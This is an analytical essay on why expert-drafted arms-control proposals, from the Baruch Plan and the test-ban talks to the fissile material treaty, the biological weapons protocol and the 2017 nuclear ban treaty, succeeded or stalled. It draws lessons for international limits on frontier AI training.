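Baruch's main addition was punishment. The original plan had relied on transparency and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over penalties for atomic violations. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the Council's rules. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that after Baruch's speech, delegates were privately calling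 the clause "unrealistic". But Baruch had told the American public that it was essential, which made it hard for him to drop.

The order of the steps was probably a greater obstacle in Moscow. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards: American ignorance of its uranium and thorium, and American ignorance of its research. The United States was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its resources and research before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

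Gromyko's plan was no more acceptable to Washington, because it required the United States to disarm first. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Four weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies under the Security Council. Skobeltsyn had improved the Soviet argument without changing Soviet aims. The historian David Holloway, who used Stalin's papers to write the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that this approval doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

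On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, apparently by mistake. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

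#### Whether the original could have succeeded

Baruch's changes made the plan easier for Stalin to refuse, but the original would almost certainly have failed too. The original also had the United States give up its bombs last. Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own in August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the Soviet bomb.

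Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than were necessary. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because they doubted their reduced army could defend Europe without it. They also expected to stay ahead for many years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the Americans where to bomb Soviet atomic plants. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They had far fewer Soviet sources than American, but the cables Holloway describes support their conclusion.

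The experts clearly shaped the American position, which was based on Oppenheimer's draft, but they had almost no influence over what happened next. Many scientists were busy with a fight over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home, and Baruch's appointment caught them unprepared. The plan reached official talks, the third stage on the five-stage scale. The text voted on in December doesn't count as adopted, because the rival state had not agreed to it.

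### The sealed stations and the test ban of 1963

Governments asked scientists for help before the scientists proposed a way to check a ban on nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev sponsored an official conference in Geneva in 1958, where experts compared air sampling, seismometers and other ways to detect explosions. Tests in the atmosphere release radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away, but a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. So the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

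The idea of sealed stations came from the Pugwash Conferences, international meetings of scientists that began in 1957. In September 1962 American and Soviet participants in London suggested putting automatic seismometers, soon known as "black boxes", inside the countries that were testing nuclear weapons. The stations would need no foreign staff. An international body would collect the sealed records, and the seals would show whether the host had interfered. With instruments closer to the source, seismologists could identify more tremors as earthquakes, and inspectors would have fewer doubtful sites to visit.

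The proposal reached Khrushchev within three months, partly because several participants also advised their governments. In a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, he accepted three such stations on Soviet territory and offered two or three inspections a year.

Kennedy's government wanted more inspections than the Soviet Union would accept. In August 1960 the United States had suggested 20 and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that after Khrushchev's letter the Americans went from 10 or 12 inspections to 10 and finally to seven, but the Soviet side wouldn't go above three. Hansard's *Nuclear Tests* records a member of the British parliament asking whether both sides might accept nine or ten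 automatic stations in return for fewer inspections.

A misunderstanding had made the gap worse. Khrushchev wrote that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet colleague that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev may have believed he was accepting an American offer, only to find that the Americans wanted more inspections. People who discuss numbers informally should write them down and agree on whether anyone has authorised them.

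The table uses assumed odds to illustrate what the two sides were arguing about. It gives the chance that at least one inspection catches a breach. The calculation uses the earlier formula for sampling declared chips, which applies here if each inspection has the same independent chance of catching the breach.

| Chance per inspection | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
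| 5% | 14% | 30% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 79% | 99% |
| 40% | 78% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If each inspection has a 20 per cent chance of success, three inspections give about an even chance of at least one success, and seven give a fairly good chance. At 40 per cent, three inspections are almost as good as seven at 20. Sealed stations that doubled the inspectors' odds by telling them where to look could therefore have closed the gap without either side changing its number. In 1963 few officials trusted seismology enough to rely on that. The Senate would also have had to approve a treaty, and sceptical senators could compare seven with three more easily than they could judge how well a seismometer worked.

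Governments solved the problem by dropping the part that needed inspections. According to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, Khrushchev signalled in July 1963 that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, an alternative the West had long favoured. The three powers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August, and it took effect in October. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each state can monitor compliance from outside the others' borders. The treaty included neither the sealed stations nor the inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

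The evidence for Pugwash's influence is therefore mixed. The sealed stations entered the leaders' letters very quickly, which is rare for an unofficial idea. But the partial ban came from governments. According to Time's chronology, the West had proposed a phased treaty beginning with atmospheric tests, and Russia had refused it, before March 1960. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public fear of fallout also gave both leaders strong reasons to agree on something. Even in the month the treaty took effect, Pugwash (1963) ran a newsletter item headed "Is Pugwash becoming Sterile?"

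### Unofficial talks before the ABM Treaty of 1972

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists who had advised the government on these systems came to believe that they made nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles, and one of them also has 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile 80 per cent of the time. If its rival fires all its missiles first, the interceptors stop about 80 and 920 get through. If the country with interceptors attacks first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, its rival has only 100 left to fire back, and about 20 get through. Interceptors would therefore be very useful to a country that struck first and nearly useless to one that was struck first. A rival who saw this would probably build more missiles.

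Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made the case for limiting missile defences to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. Later that year Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, started a smaller series of Soviet-American meetings. The scientists supplied the argument and left the treaty to officials.

Both sides could pass the argument on to their governments. Henry Kissinger took part in Doty's group before he became President Nixon's national security adviser. A leading Soviet participant, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Even so, progress was slow. Many Soviet scientists found it odd that anyone would object to defence, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, took the same view when he met President Johnson in June 1967. A year later Moscow agreed to discuss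 limits on defences and offensive missiles together.

Officials changed the scientists' idea a good deal. The scientists' reasoning put the safest number of interceptors close to zero, but the treaty that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow, and the United States could finish one that protected its missiles. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites, which could detect the large radars these systems need. The treaty stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

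This case is better evidence of the experts' influence than the test ban, because Soviet policy moved towards an argument that Soviet scientists had been hearing for four years. But Washington announced in September 1967, between Kosygin's refusal and Moscow's change of mind, that it would build its own ABM system. Soviet leaders may simply have wanted to limit a race they expected to lose. American politics also favoured limits, since many voters did not want interceptors near their cities and the Senate came within one vote of stopping the programme in 1969. Zaidi and Dafoe cite James Cameron's history of these events as an example of public opinion influencing nuclear arms control.

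### The seismic project of 1986

The fourth group of experts ran an experiment instead of drafting a text. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main nuclear test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, arranged the agreement. The Reagan administration doubted that a complete ban on nuclear tests could be verified, and they wanted to show that scientists could do it.

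Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev, so he could take the proposal directly to him. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. Foreign instruments could help show that he was keeping his word. By July 1986 American scientists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan, not far from the Semipalatinsk test site. Private donors paid for the American side. The US government took no part and continued testing.

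When Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, the Americans on the project had to switch off their instruments during them. The two governments later began to cooperate on verification themselves, but with a different aim, which was to verify limits on the size of tests. A 1974 treaty already limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT, but the US Senate had not approved it, and the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988, each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American officials relied mainly on a cable buried close to the bomb, which they trusted more than seismometers. The two countries signed detailed inspection rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

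The experts wanted to end nuclear tests but got better measurement of them instead. Still, theirs were the first Western instruments the Soviet Union had allowed so close to its main test site, and two years later official teams were working there. Other factors also contributed. Gorbachev's government accepted foreign inspectors under the Stockholm agreement on troop movements in September 1986, and the Reagan administration had been asking for measurements at Soviet test sites before the NRDC became involved. The project probably made the official experiment easier to arrange, but there is no good evidence that the experiment depended on it.

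### Three explanations of expert influence

In *The emergence of cooperation* (2009), an article first printed in 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that an "epistemic community" in the United States created the idea of nuclear arms control. An epistemic community is a network of specialists who agree on how a problem works and what governments should do about it. No leader had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders depended on the specialists' theories and models. In Adler's account, American experts first worked out the theory, and their government then chose it as the basis for negotiations. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty put them into practice. If he is right, meetings such as Pugwash mattered mainly as a way to teach the Soviet side a theory that already had support in the United States.

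Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, pays more attention to access. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argues that what scientists can achieve depends on how a country makes decisions. The Soviet system was closed to most people, but someone who reached the leader could see an idea become policy quickly. The American system had many more ways in, through Congress, the press and several departments, but also many people who could block a proposal. The 1986 project fits this argument well. Velikhov needed to persuade one man, while the NRDC could raise money and send equipment abroad but couldn't make its own government stop testing. Evangelista also noticed that as the Soviet system opened up, scientists found it easier to be heard but harder to get their way, because their opponents could be heard too.

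Sceptics think both accounts give experts too much credit. They argue that leaders decide what they want and then pick advisers who recommend it. Stalin's approval of inspection bodies in 1946 is a clear case of expert advice serving a fixed policy. The ABM Treaty also had supporters who cared little for the scientists' theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons: to disarm, to make war less likely by keeping the balance stable, and to gain an advantage over a rival. It argues that the ABM Treaty's backers managed to serve all three at once. If so, agreement on the treaty doesn't show that everyone accepted the experts' reasons for it.

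Later events partly support the sceptics. The 1972 agreements fitted the ideas of Thomas Schelling, one of the main theorists of arms control, but by 1985, as Cameron describes, he was complaining that the negotiations had "gone off the tracks" and no longer aimed at stability. Governments that had really absorbed the theory might have followed it for longer.

The 1963 test ban treaty is harder for the sceptics to explain. Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all seem to have wanted a complete ban on tests, but doubts about seismology, and domestic opponents who used those doubts, stood in the way. Better technical evidence might therefore have changed the outcome, even though the leaders' aims were already settled. The cases suggest that leaders decided whether to have a limit, while experts had more say over its form and how soon governments could check compliance.

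### Conditions common to the successes

| Condition | 1946 | 1963 | 1972 | 1986–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaderships wanted some limit or check for their own reasons | No | Yes | Yes, from about 1968 | Yes, though for different ends |
| Experts could reach a leader or senior officials | In Washington, until Baruch took over | In both capitals | In both capitals | Mainly in Moscow |
| Both sides accepted the means of checking | No | Yes, from outside | Yes, by satellite | Yes, at agreed test sites |
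| Neither side had to give up a major advantage first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments cut the idea down | No, Baruch made it harsher | To tests above ground | To a ceiling on interceptors | To measuring tests under an existing limit |

Drafters usually work hardest for access, but of all the conditions, access least distinguishes the successes from the failure. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was officially commissioned in 1946 and still failed. Contact with the rival's experts may matter more, since it was the only one of the four drafts written by scientists from one country alone. But the lack of contact probably didn't decide the outcome, because Soviet scientists could hardly have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb.

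The other conditions distinguish the three successes from the failure more clearly. In each success, both governments had their own reasons to want an agreement, could check it by means the other would tolerate, and did not have to disarm before their rival did. Four cases involving the same two countries can't prove that these conditions are necessary, and meeting them is not always enough. In early 1963 both leaders wanted a complete test ban, but the talks failed over a difference of four inspections a year.

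For an AI limit, the third and fourth conditions look hardest to meet. A cap on training needs inspectors on site, so it resembles a ban on underground tests more than one on atmospheric tests. It could also put Beijing off by preserving the American lead, as the hardwired pause might. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

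Zaidi and Dafoe add several reasons why AI may be harder to control than the bomb. Private companies lead the work, AI is already valuable throughout the economy, and its dangers are less obvious than a destroyed city. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody knows of a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being an advantage.

The successes also suggest that drafters should write a smaller agreement in advance. Khrushchev and Kennedy could move to a partial ban within weeks because Western governments had been proposing one for years. The drafters of a compute cap could attach a reduced version that needs only a chip registry and chip counts at the largest declared sites. They should decide beforehand which parts of the cap they could give up without defeating its purpose. The 1963 treaty ended most fallout, but it let the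 nuclear powers keep developing new weapons through underground tests.

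## Recognising when an expert draft has stalled

An expert draft can still succeed after years of delay. American scientists had been arguing against missile defences for four years before Moscow agreed to discuss limits on them. A draft has stalled when nobody who could take it to the next stage is trying to, or when a state that can block it has refused and nobody is negotiating over its objections. A treaty on nuclear materials and a protocol on biological weapons have both stalled. Governments can also divert a draft by adopting a different text that leaves out parts its drafters thought essential, as they did with a model treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons.

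### The fissile material treaty

A nuclear bomb needs a fissile material to sustain its chain reaction, in practice either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. *A Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty* (Meyer, 2009) traces the idea of banning the production of these materials for weapons to a UN resolution of 1957. In 1993 the General Assembly called by consensus for a verifiable treaty. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, set up a committee to discuss one, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to aim for a finished text within five years, but there was still none by the end of 2005.

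The Conference decides everything by consensus, including whether to start work, so a single member can block negotiations from starting. Pakistan has been the main state blocking them since 2009, objecting that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stocks. BASIC (2013), a nuclear policy think tank, distinguishes a "cut-off", which only stops production, from a broader treaty that also deals with existing material.

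Suppose one state has 600 kilograms of weapons plutonium, its rival has 300, and a bomb takes five. A production cut-off would leave them with enough for 120 and 60 bombs, and the weaker state would have no way to catch up. A treaty that also covered existing stocks could narrow the gap, but the stronger state would have to declare its material and give some up. A freeze on AI chips would divide leading and trailing countries in the same way.

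The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of outside experts founded in 2006 with members from countries with and without nuclear weapons, produced a complete draft treaty in 2009. *A Fissile Material (Cut-Off) Treaty* contains articles on definitions, verification, declarations, a new organisation and responses to violations, each with an explanation. Arend Meerburg, a former Dutch arms-control negotiator who worked on the draft, called it "a kind of exercise", according to WISE's *Draft fissile materials cutoff pact*.

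That September Japan, Canada and the Netherlands submitted the draft to the Conference, which published it as an official document in all the UN's official languages. The three governments noted that it did not represent their official positions, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IPFM draft FM(C)T now official document of United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2010). On the five-stage scale, the draft had only been cited, because a UN document number shows only that some government was willing to circulate a text.

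The draft showed how a treaty could work, but the dispute was about whether to negotiate one and what it should cover. President Clinton supported a verifiable treaty, the Bush administration submitted its own draft without international verification in May 2006 (Meerburg and von Hippel 2009), and President Obama promised a verifiable treaty again in April 2009. Neither change in American policy got the talks started. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had already said they no longer produced these materials for weapons, so a treaty would have changed little for them and they had less reason to spend political effort on it.

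### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Over 50,000 people worked in a secret Soviet programme that violated it, and the West learned of the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, VEREX, to examine possible ways of verifying the ban. A separate body of diplomats, the Ad Hoc Group, began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. The diplomats produced the resulting text, although *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to VEREX.

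By 2001 the diplomats had a 343-page text full of brackets marking disputed wording. In March their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. The new Bush administration said nothing for three months while it reviewed its policy. In *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*, Brugger reported signs that the administration might reject the compromise, which it did on 25 July.

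The U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains the reasons that the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave. His main one was that methods that worked for chemical weapons would not work for biology. A few recognisable plants make the chemicals needed for nerve gas, so inspectors can visit them all, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself. By contrast, the United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of biological sites that might be relevant, and the list kept changing. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those:

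chance of a visit = share of relevant sites declared × share of declared sites visited

If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 and received 100 visits a year, the average site would have a 1% chance of a visit each year (5% declared × 20% of those visited), or about 10% over ten years. A government with something to hide could lower that chance further by using a site it did not have to declare.

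Mahley gave several other reasons:

- Visits could expose American research on defences against biological weapons.
- Inspectors might learn trade secrets even from innocent details. A plant's capacity, for instance, can reveal the size of its market.
- A rival could make false accusations that a company could refute only by disclosing more.
- The text did not meet conditions that the US Senate would require before approving it.
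- Some countries wanted the protocol to end the export controls that restrict their access to biotechnology, and Washington refused to turn a disarmament treaty into a trade treaty.

Supporters of the protocol wanted declarations, visits and investigations on demand to make a government less confident that it could hide a secret programme. They did not expect visits to find every one. The U.S. State Department's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) reports that James Leonard, a former American disarmament negotiator, told Congress two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would improve US security despite its flaws. Mahley's argument is strong against the claim that the protocol would detect violations but weaker against the claim that it would deter them. However, deterrence is hard to test, and the US government thought the burden on its companies and laboratories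 was certain.

The change of government probably explains the timing of the rejection better than the reasons for it. Mahley insisted that the United States had voiced the same concerns since 1995. The talks might also have failed without him, because other states were withholding consent until they got what they wanted on trade. Some fifty countries had just urged the group to finish. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, reported that some delegates suspected a number of these countries of endorsing the text to "score cheap points", since they knew an American refusal was coming. A late rush of support can mean that governments no longer expect to have to keep their promises.

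*United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that Washington rejected both Tóth's text and any further attempt to negotiate such an agreement. The members settled for annual meetings and, from 2006, a support office with three full-time staff.

### The model convention and the 2017 treaty

In April 1997 experts and campaigners published a model Nuclear Weapons Convention, the first version of the draft treaty that Ban Ki-moon praised in 2008. Costa Rica had the UN circulate it that year and, with Malaysia, submitted an updated version in 2007. The drafters did not expect governments to sign the text as it stood. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Weapons Convention* lists among their aims showing that abolition was feasible and preparing societies for when governments were willing to negotiate.

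The draft sets out five phases. States would take their weapons off alert, remove them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles, disable the warheads, and then destroy the cores and place the material under international control. The United States and Russia would make the deepest cuts at first. Inspectors could make routine and surprise visits. Citizens would have a duty to report violations, and those who did would have a right to asylum. According to Abolition 2000 (2023), a network of campaign groups, a state joining early could also choose to be bound only once other listed nuclear-capable states had ratified. An agreement to limit AI could include the same option, so that a cautious government could ratify without being bound alone.

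Governments never negotiated this text. Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people, and many participants began to press for an immediate ban. In late 2015 they obtained a UN working group that could decide by majority vote, so no single state could block it. Brazil proposed to the group that the weapons be prohibited first, with elimination and verification left for later. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining.

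| Matter | Model convention | 2017 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the draft | Experts and campaigners | The conference's president, a Costa Rican ambassador |
| Elimination of weapons | Five phases, set out in advance | Details left until a nuclear-armed state joins |
| Verification | Declarations, inspections, sensors and citizens' reports | Inspections in outline, by an authority that the parties will choose later |
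| Victims of nuclear use and tests | Not a central concern | Parties must help them and clean up the environment |

Abolition 2000 calls the model "an inspiration" for the treaty, but it helped to promote the model and so has a reason to see a connection. It acknowledges that the treaty lacks the model's procedures for destroying weapons and checking that nobody rebuilds them. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to the states behind the humanitarian conferences. *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the president of the talks based her first draft on what states had broadly agreed in March and left out several controversial proposals. The treaty probably owes the model its general aim, a persistent sponsor in Costa Rica and twenty years of familiarity with the idea, but it adopted few of the detailed provisions that had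 made the model useful to a negotiator.

#### Whether the treaty is a success

The 2017 treaty has reached the last stage of the scale, but its members own none of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

In *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament*, Herzog (2026) argues that critics misread the treaty when they judge it by warhead numbers or fault its lack of verification. Its supporters want to stigmatise nuclear weapons first and build the institutions for disarmament over a longer period. *Treaty Law to Signal to Outsiders* (2022) likewise argues that the treaty is mainly a signal to states that have not joined.

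There is some evidence of such influence. The parties held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the coalition that promoted the treaty, pointed out that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France had widened its compensation law, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Neither step reduces an arsenal, and both governments may have had domestic reasons for acting. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reported that members at the same conference were still stressing the need for a way to verify disarmament.

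Williams (2026), in *On Theories of Change*, is more critical and concludes that the organisers valued momentum more than membership. She interviewed American officials because most histories of the treaty come from its supporters. The officials told her that Austria had repeatedly assured them its conference was not leading to a ban, and then ended the conference with a pledge that pointed towards one. They felt misled, which made later cooperation harder. Yet officials from the Obama and Trump administrations told her that they never seriously discussed joining the negotiations. If so, waiting for the United States would have gained the organisers very little.

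The treaty succeeds as a statement of what most of its members believe, but it has not worked so far as a limit on nuclear weapons. It is too recent to judge as a long campaign to change opinion. A similar AI treaty might persuade some researchers or investors to avoid certain projects, even if it restrained no frontier developer. Drafters who choose this route should state in advance what they expect within, say, ten years, such as that one close ally of a leading power will join. Otherwise they could describe any result as part of a longer plan.

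### Causes of stalling and their signs

| Cause | Visible sign | What supporters tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocking rule | The forum can't agree to start work | Moved to the General Assembly, where a majority decides | A treaty without nuclear-armed states |
| Industry or military opposition | Officials accept the aim but object to what visitors would see | Added protection for secrets to the biological protocol | Washington judged it insufficient |
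| Unverifiable terms | A government says no amendment would help | Left verification until after the 2017 ban | Quick adoption, with the gap still open in 2026 |
| Support only from states without the technology | The votes in favour come from states with nothing to give up | Put public pressure on allies of nuclear-armed states | None of those allies has joined |
| A change of government | Officials stop commenting during a policy review, or a sponsor's money ends | Waited for the next government, or found other sponsors | Mixed |
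| Loss of urgency | Target dates pass and nobody sets new ones | Updated and resubmitted the model convention; held conferences on nuclear harm | The conferences revived the subject but not the model |

A change of government can affect the drafters too, as it did in Norway. The Norwegian government had been the main funder of the campaign for a nuclear ban and had hosted the first of the three conferences. A right-wing coalition won the 2013 election and ended the funding. The campaign survived because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others gave money, and because Mexico and Austria hosted the later conferences. A draft that depended on a single supportive ministry might not have survived.

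A draft usually stalls for several reasons at once. A drafter can separate them by asking which would remain if the others were removed. Under majority voting, talks on fissile material could begin, but Pakistan could still refuse to sign a treaty, so the disagreement about stocks is a deeper cause than the consensus rule. That rule did not prevent the Conference on Disarmament from completing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, when the major powers wanted it.

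Moving to another forum may only postpone a veto. In 1996 India blocked the test-ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which endorsed it, but the treaty still cannot enter into force without India's ratification. Before changing forum, drafters should find out whether the objecting state could still stop the agreement later, or make it pointless by staying out.

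The most useful sign is probably how a government answers when asked what change would satisfy it. In early 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev were four inspections apart, so they could still negotiate over the number. Mahley left nothing to negotiate when he said that no modification would make the protocol work. Silence is harder to interpret, because a new government may really need three months to review a policy. A drafter could ask when the review will end and treat a missed date as a warning.

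Drafters should also check whether their text still addresses the concerns of the states it is meant to restrain. Williams compares two UN working groups on nuclear disarmament. The first group's 2013 report discussed the security concerns of nuclear-armed states and the need to talk to them, but the second group's work in 2016 left these concerns out. By then, months before any vote on a treaty, its supporters had stopped writing for the nuclear powers.

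### What existing agreements suggest for AI

Wasil and colleagues draw lessons for AI from five arrangements that governments adopted: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of weapons and related technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The stalled cases support some of their lessons and complicate others.

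The Soviet biological weapons programme is good evidence that verification is essential, but demanding it can also prevent an agreement. The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it verified too little and revealed too much. The sponsors of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty got their text adopted quickly by postponing verification. A text can be adopted without verification, but rivals won't rely on the limit it sets. If drafters postpone it, the states with the technology are likely to stay away, as the nuclear-armed states did in 2017.

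Wasil and colleagues also expect states to accept more openness about AI if they think the danger is greater. That is plausible, but it may not happen quickly, because a frightened government can want more protection and still not want foreign inspectors. In the autumn of 2001, a few months after Mahley's speech, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, yet the US government did not return to the protocol.

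Sharing benefits gives countries a reason to join a treaty. The IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons body supports peaceful chemistry. But in the biological weapons talks, the benefit some countries wanted most was an end to export controls, and that demand became one of the reasons the United States left. Offering AI chips to countries that sign a cap could cause the same quarrel if the draft doesn't specify which chips, for whom and under what conditions.

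The warning about consensus fits the fissile material case closely. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods. The other members have no procedure for expelling it, so they have coordinated some export controls outside the arrangement. For AI, a few states with most of the chips could also act together without waiting for a forum. Such a group would control the technology, unlike the parties to the 2017 treaty, but countries outside it might see it as a cartel.

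Wasil and colleagues note that international bodies often reserve power for the most capable states. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The 2017 negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban gave the nuclear powers no special role, which supporters of the ban saw as a strength. But that approach is a poor model for an AI limit that only two or three countries can carry out.

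### Arms control in 2026

A new proposal faces worse conditions today than any of these three did at the start. New START expired in February, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, UA.News reported. Russia had stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty mainly to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal.

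The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had failed too. Drafters usually shorten a text to rescue it, but if governments still can't accept a version that mostly repeats what they have already promised, their disagreement is probably not about the wording.

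The old formulas are also harder to use with three major nuclear powers. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads, any two together would have twice as many as the third, so each could argue that equality was unsafe. An agreement on frontier AI between the United States and China would avoid this difficulty as long as no third country caught up.

Perry World House is more hopeful about AI than about nuclear weapons. It thinks concern about military AI could revive cooperation on nuclear risks, and that people often exaggerate the obstacles specific to new technology. Armed forces take years to absorb a new system, so an agreement would not become outdated immediately, and commercial developers already publish some of their testing methods. These points are reasonable for AI in nuclear command systems, but they help less with a limit on training, because companies can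 finish and use a new model long before any army has absorbed the last one.

The poor political climate also makes it harder to tell why a draft has stalled. A proposal that got no official reply in 2026 might have had weak terms, or governments might have been refusing all new limits. Its drafters could compare it with other proposals put to the same governments that year. If proposals for a modest hotline and a strict cap both went unanswered, the cap's wording would probably not be the reason.

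### The limits of these comparisons

Three cases can't establish which cause matters most, because six possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and three cases can illustrate at most three of them. They also can't show how often expert drafts stall, since they were chosen because they ran into trouble. The same causes also appear in successes. For example, chemical companies had secrets to protect, but governments still agreed on inspections of their plants.

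The signs of a stall look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In early 2001 a delegate in Geneva could see a nearly finished text, a skilled chairman and wide support, and had reason to expect a protocol within the year. The missed 2005 deadline looks like a turning point for the fissile material treaty only because nothing followed. If talks opened next year, historians would probably describe the same period as slow preparation and the panel's 2009 draft as an early contribution.

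All three cases also concern weapons, so the differences Zaidi and Dafoe see between AI and the bomb apply here. AI companies have more money at stake than the opponents of the fissile material treaty did, and their customers would notice a limit. A government may find it easier to stigmatise a bomb than a product that its hospitals and schools use every day.

The biological protocol is the closest of the three to AI because it would have opened commercial laboratories to foreign visitors. But Mahley's main objection to it may not apply to AI. Frontier training currently needs large data centres, which are few and recognisable, so in that respect it resembles chemical manufacturing more than biology. That would change if better methods let developers train dangerous models on small clusters, or if a treaty tried to cover research as well as training.

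## Where the AI proposals stand with Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

By December 2026, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on wording that says people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, an idea unofficial experts had settled on earlier. No proposal to limit the training of frontier AI had got nearly as far. The table places the main proposals on the five-stage scale by what governments have done in public, so some could be a stage higher if officials have been briefed privately.

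| Proposal | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Text adopted | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024 |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | Talks opened | The White House announced in September 2026 that both countries had agreed to set one up |
| Human control over other major military actions | Cited | The US Treasury Secretary described an oral agreement in November 2026 |
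| An international body that acts on capability thresholds | Cited | 22 leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore one |
| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence | Cited, by a legislator | A member of the US Congress called for both in November 2026 |
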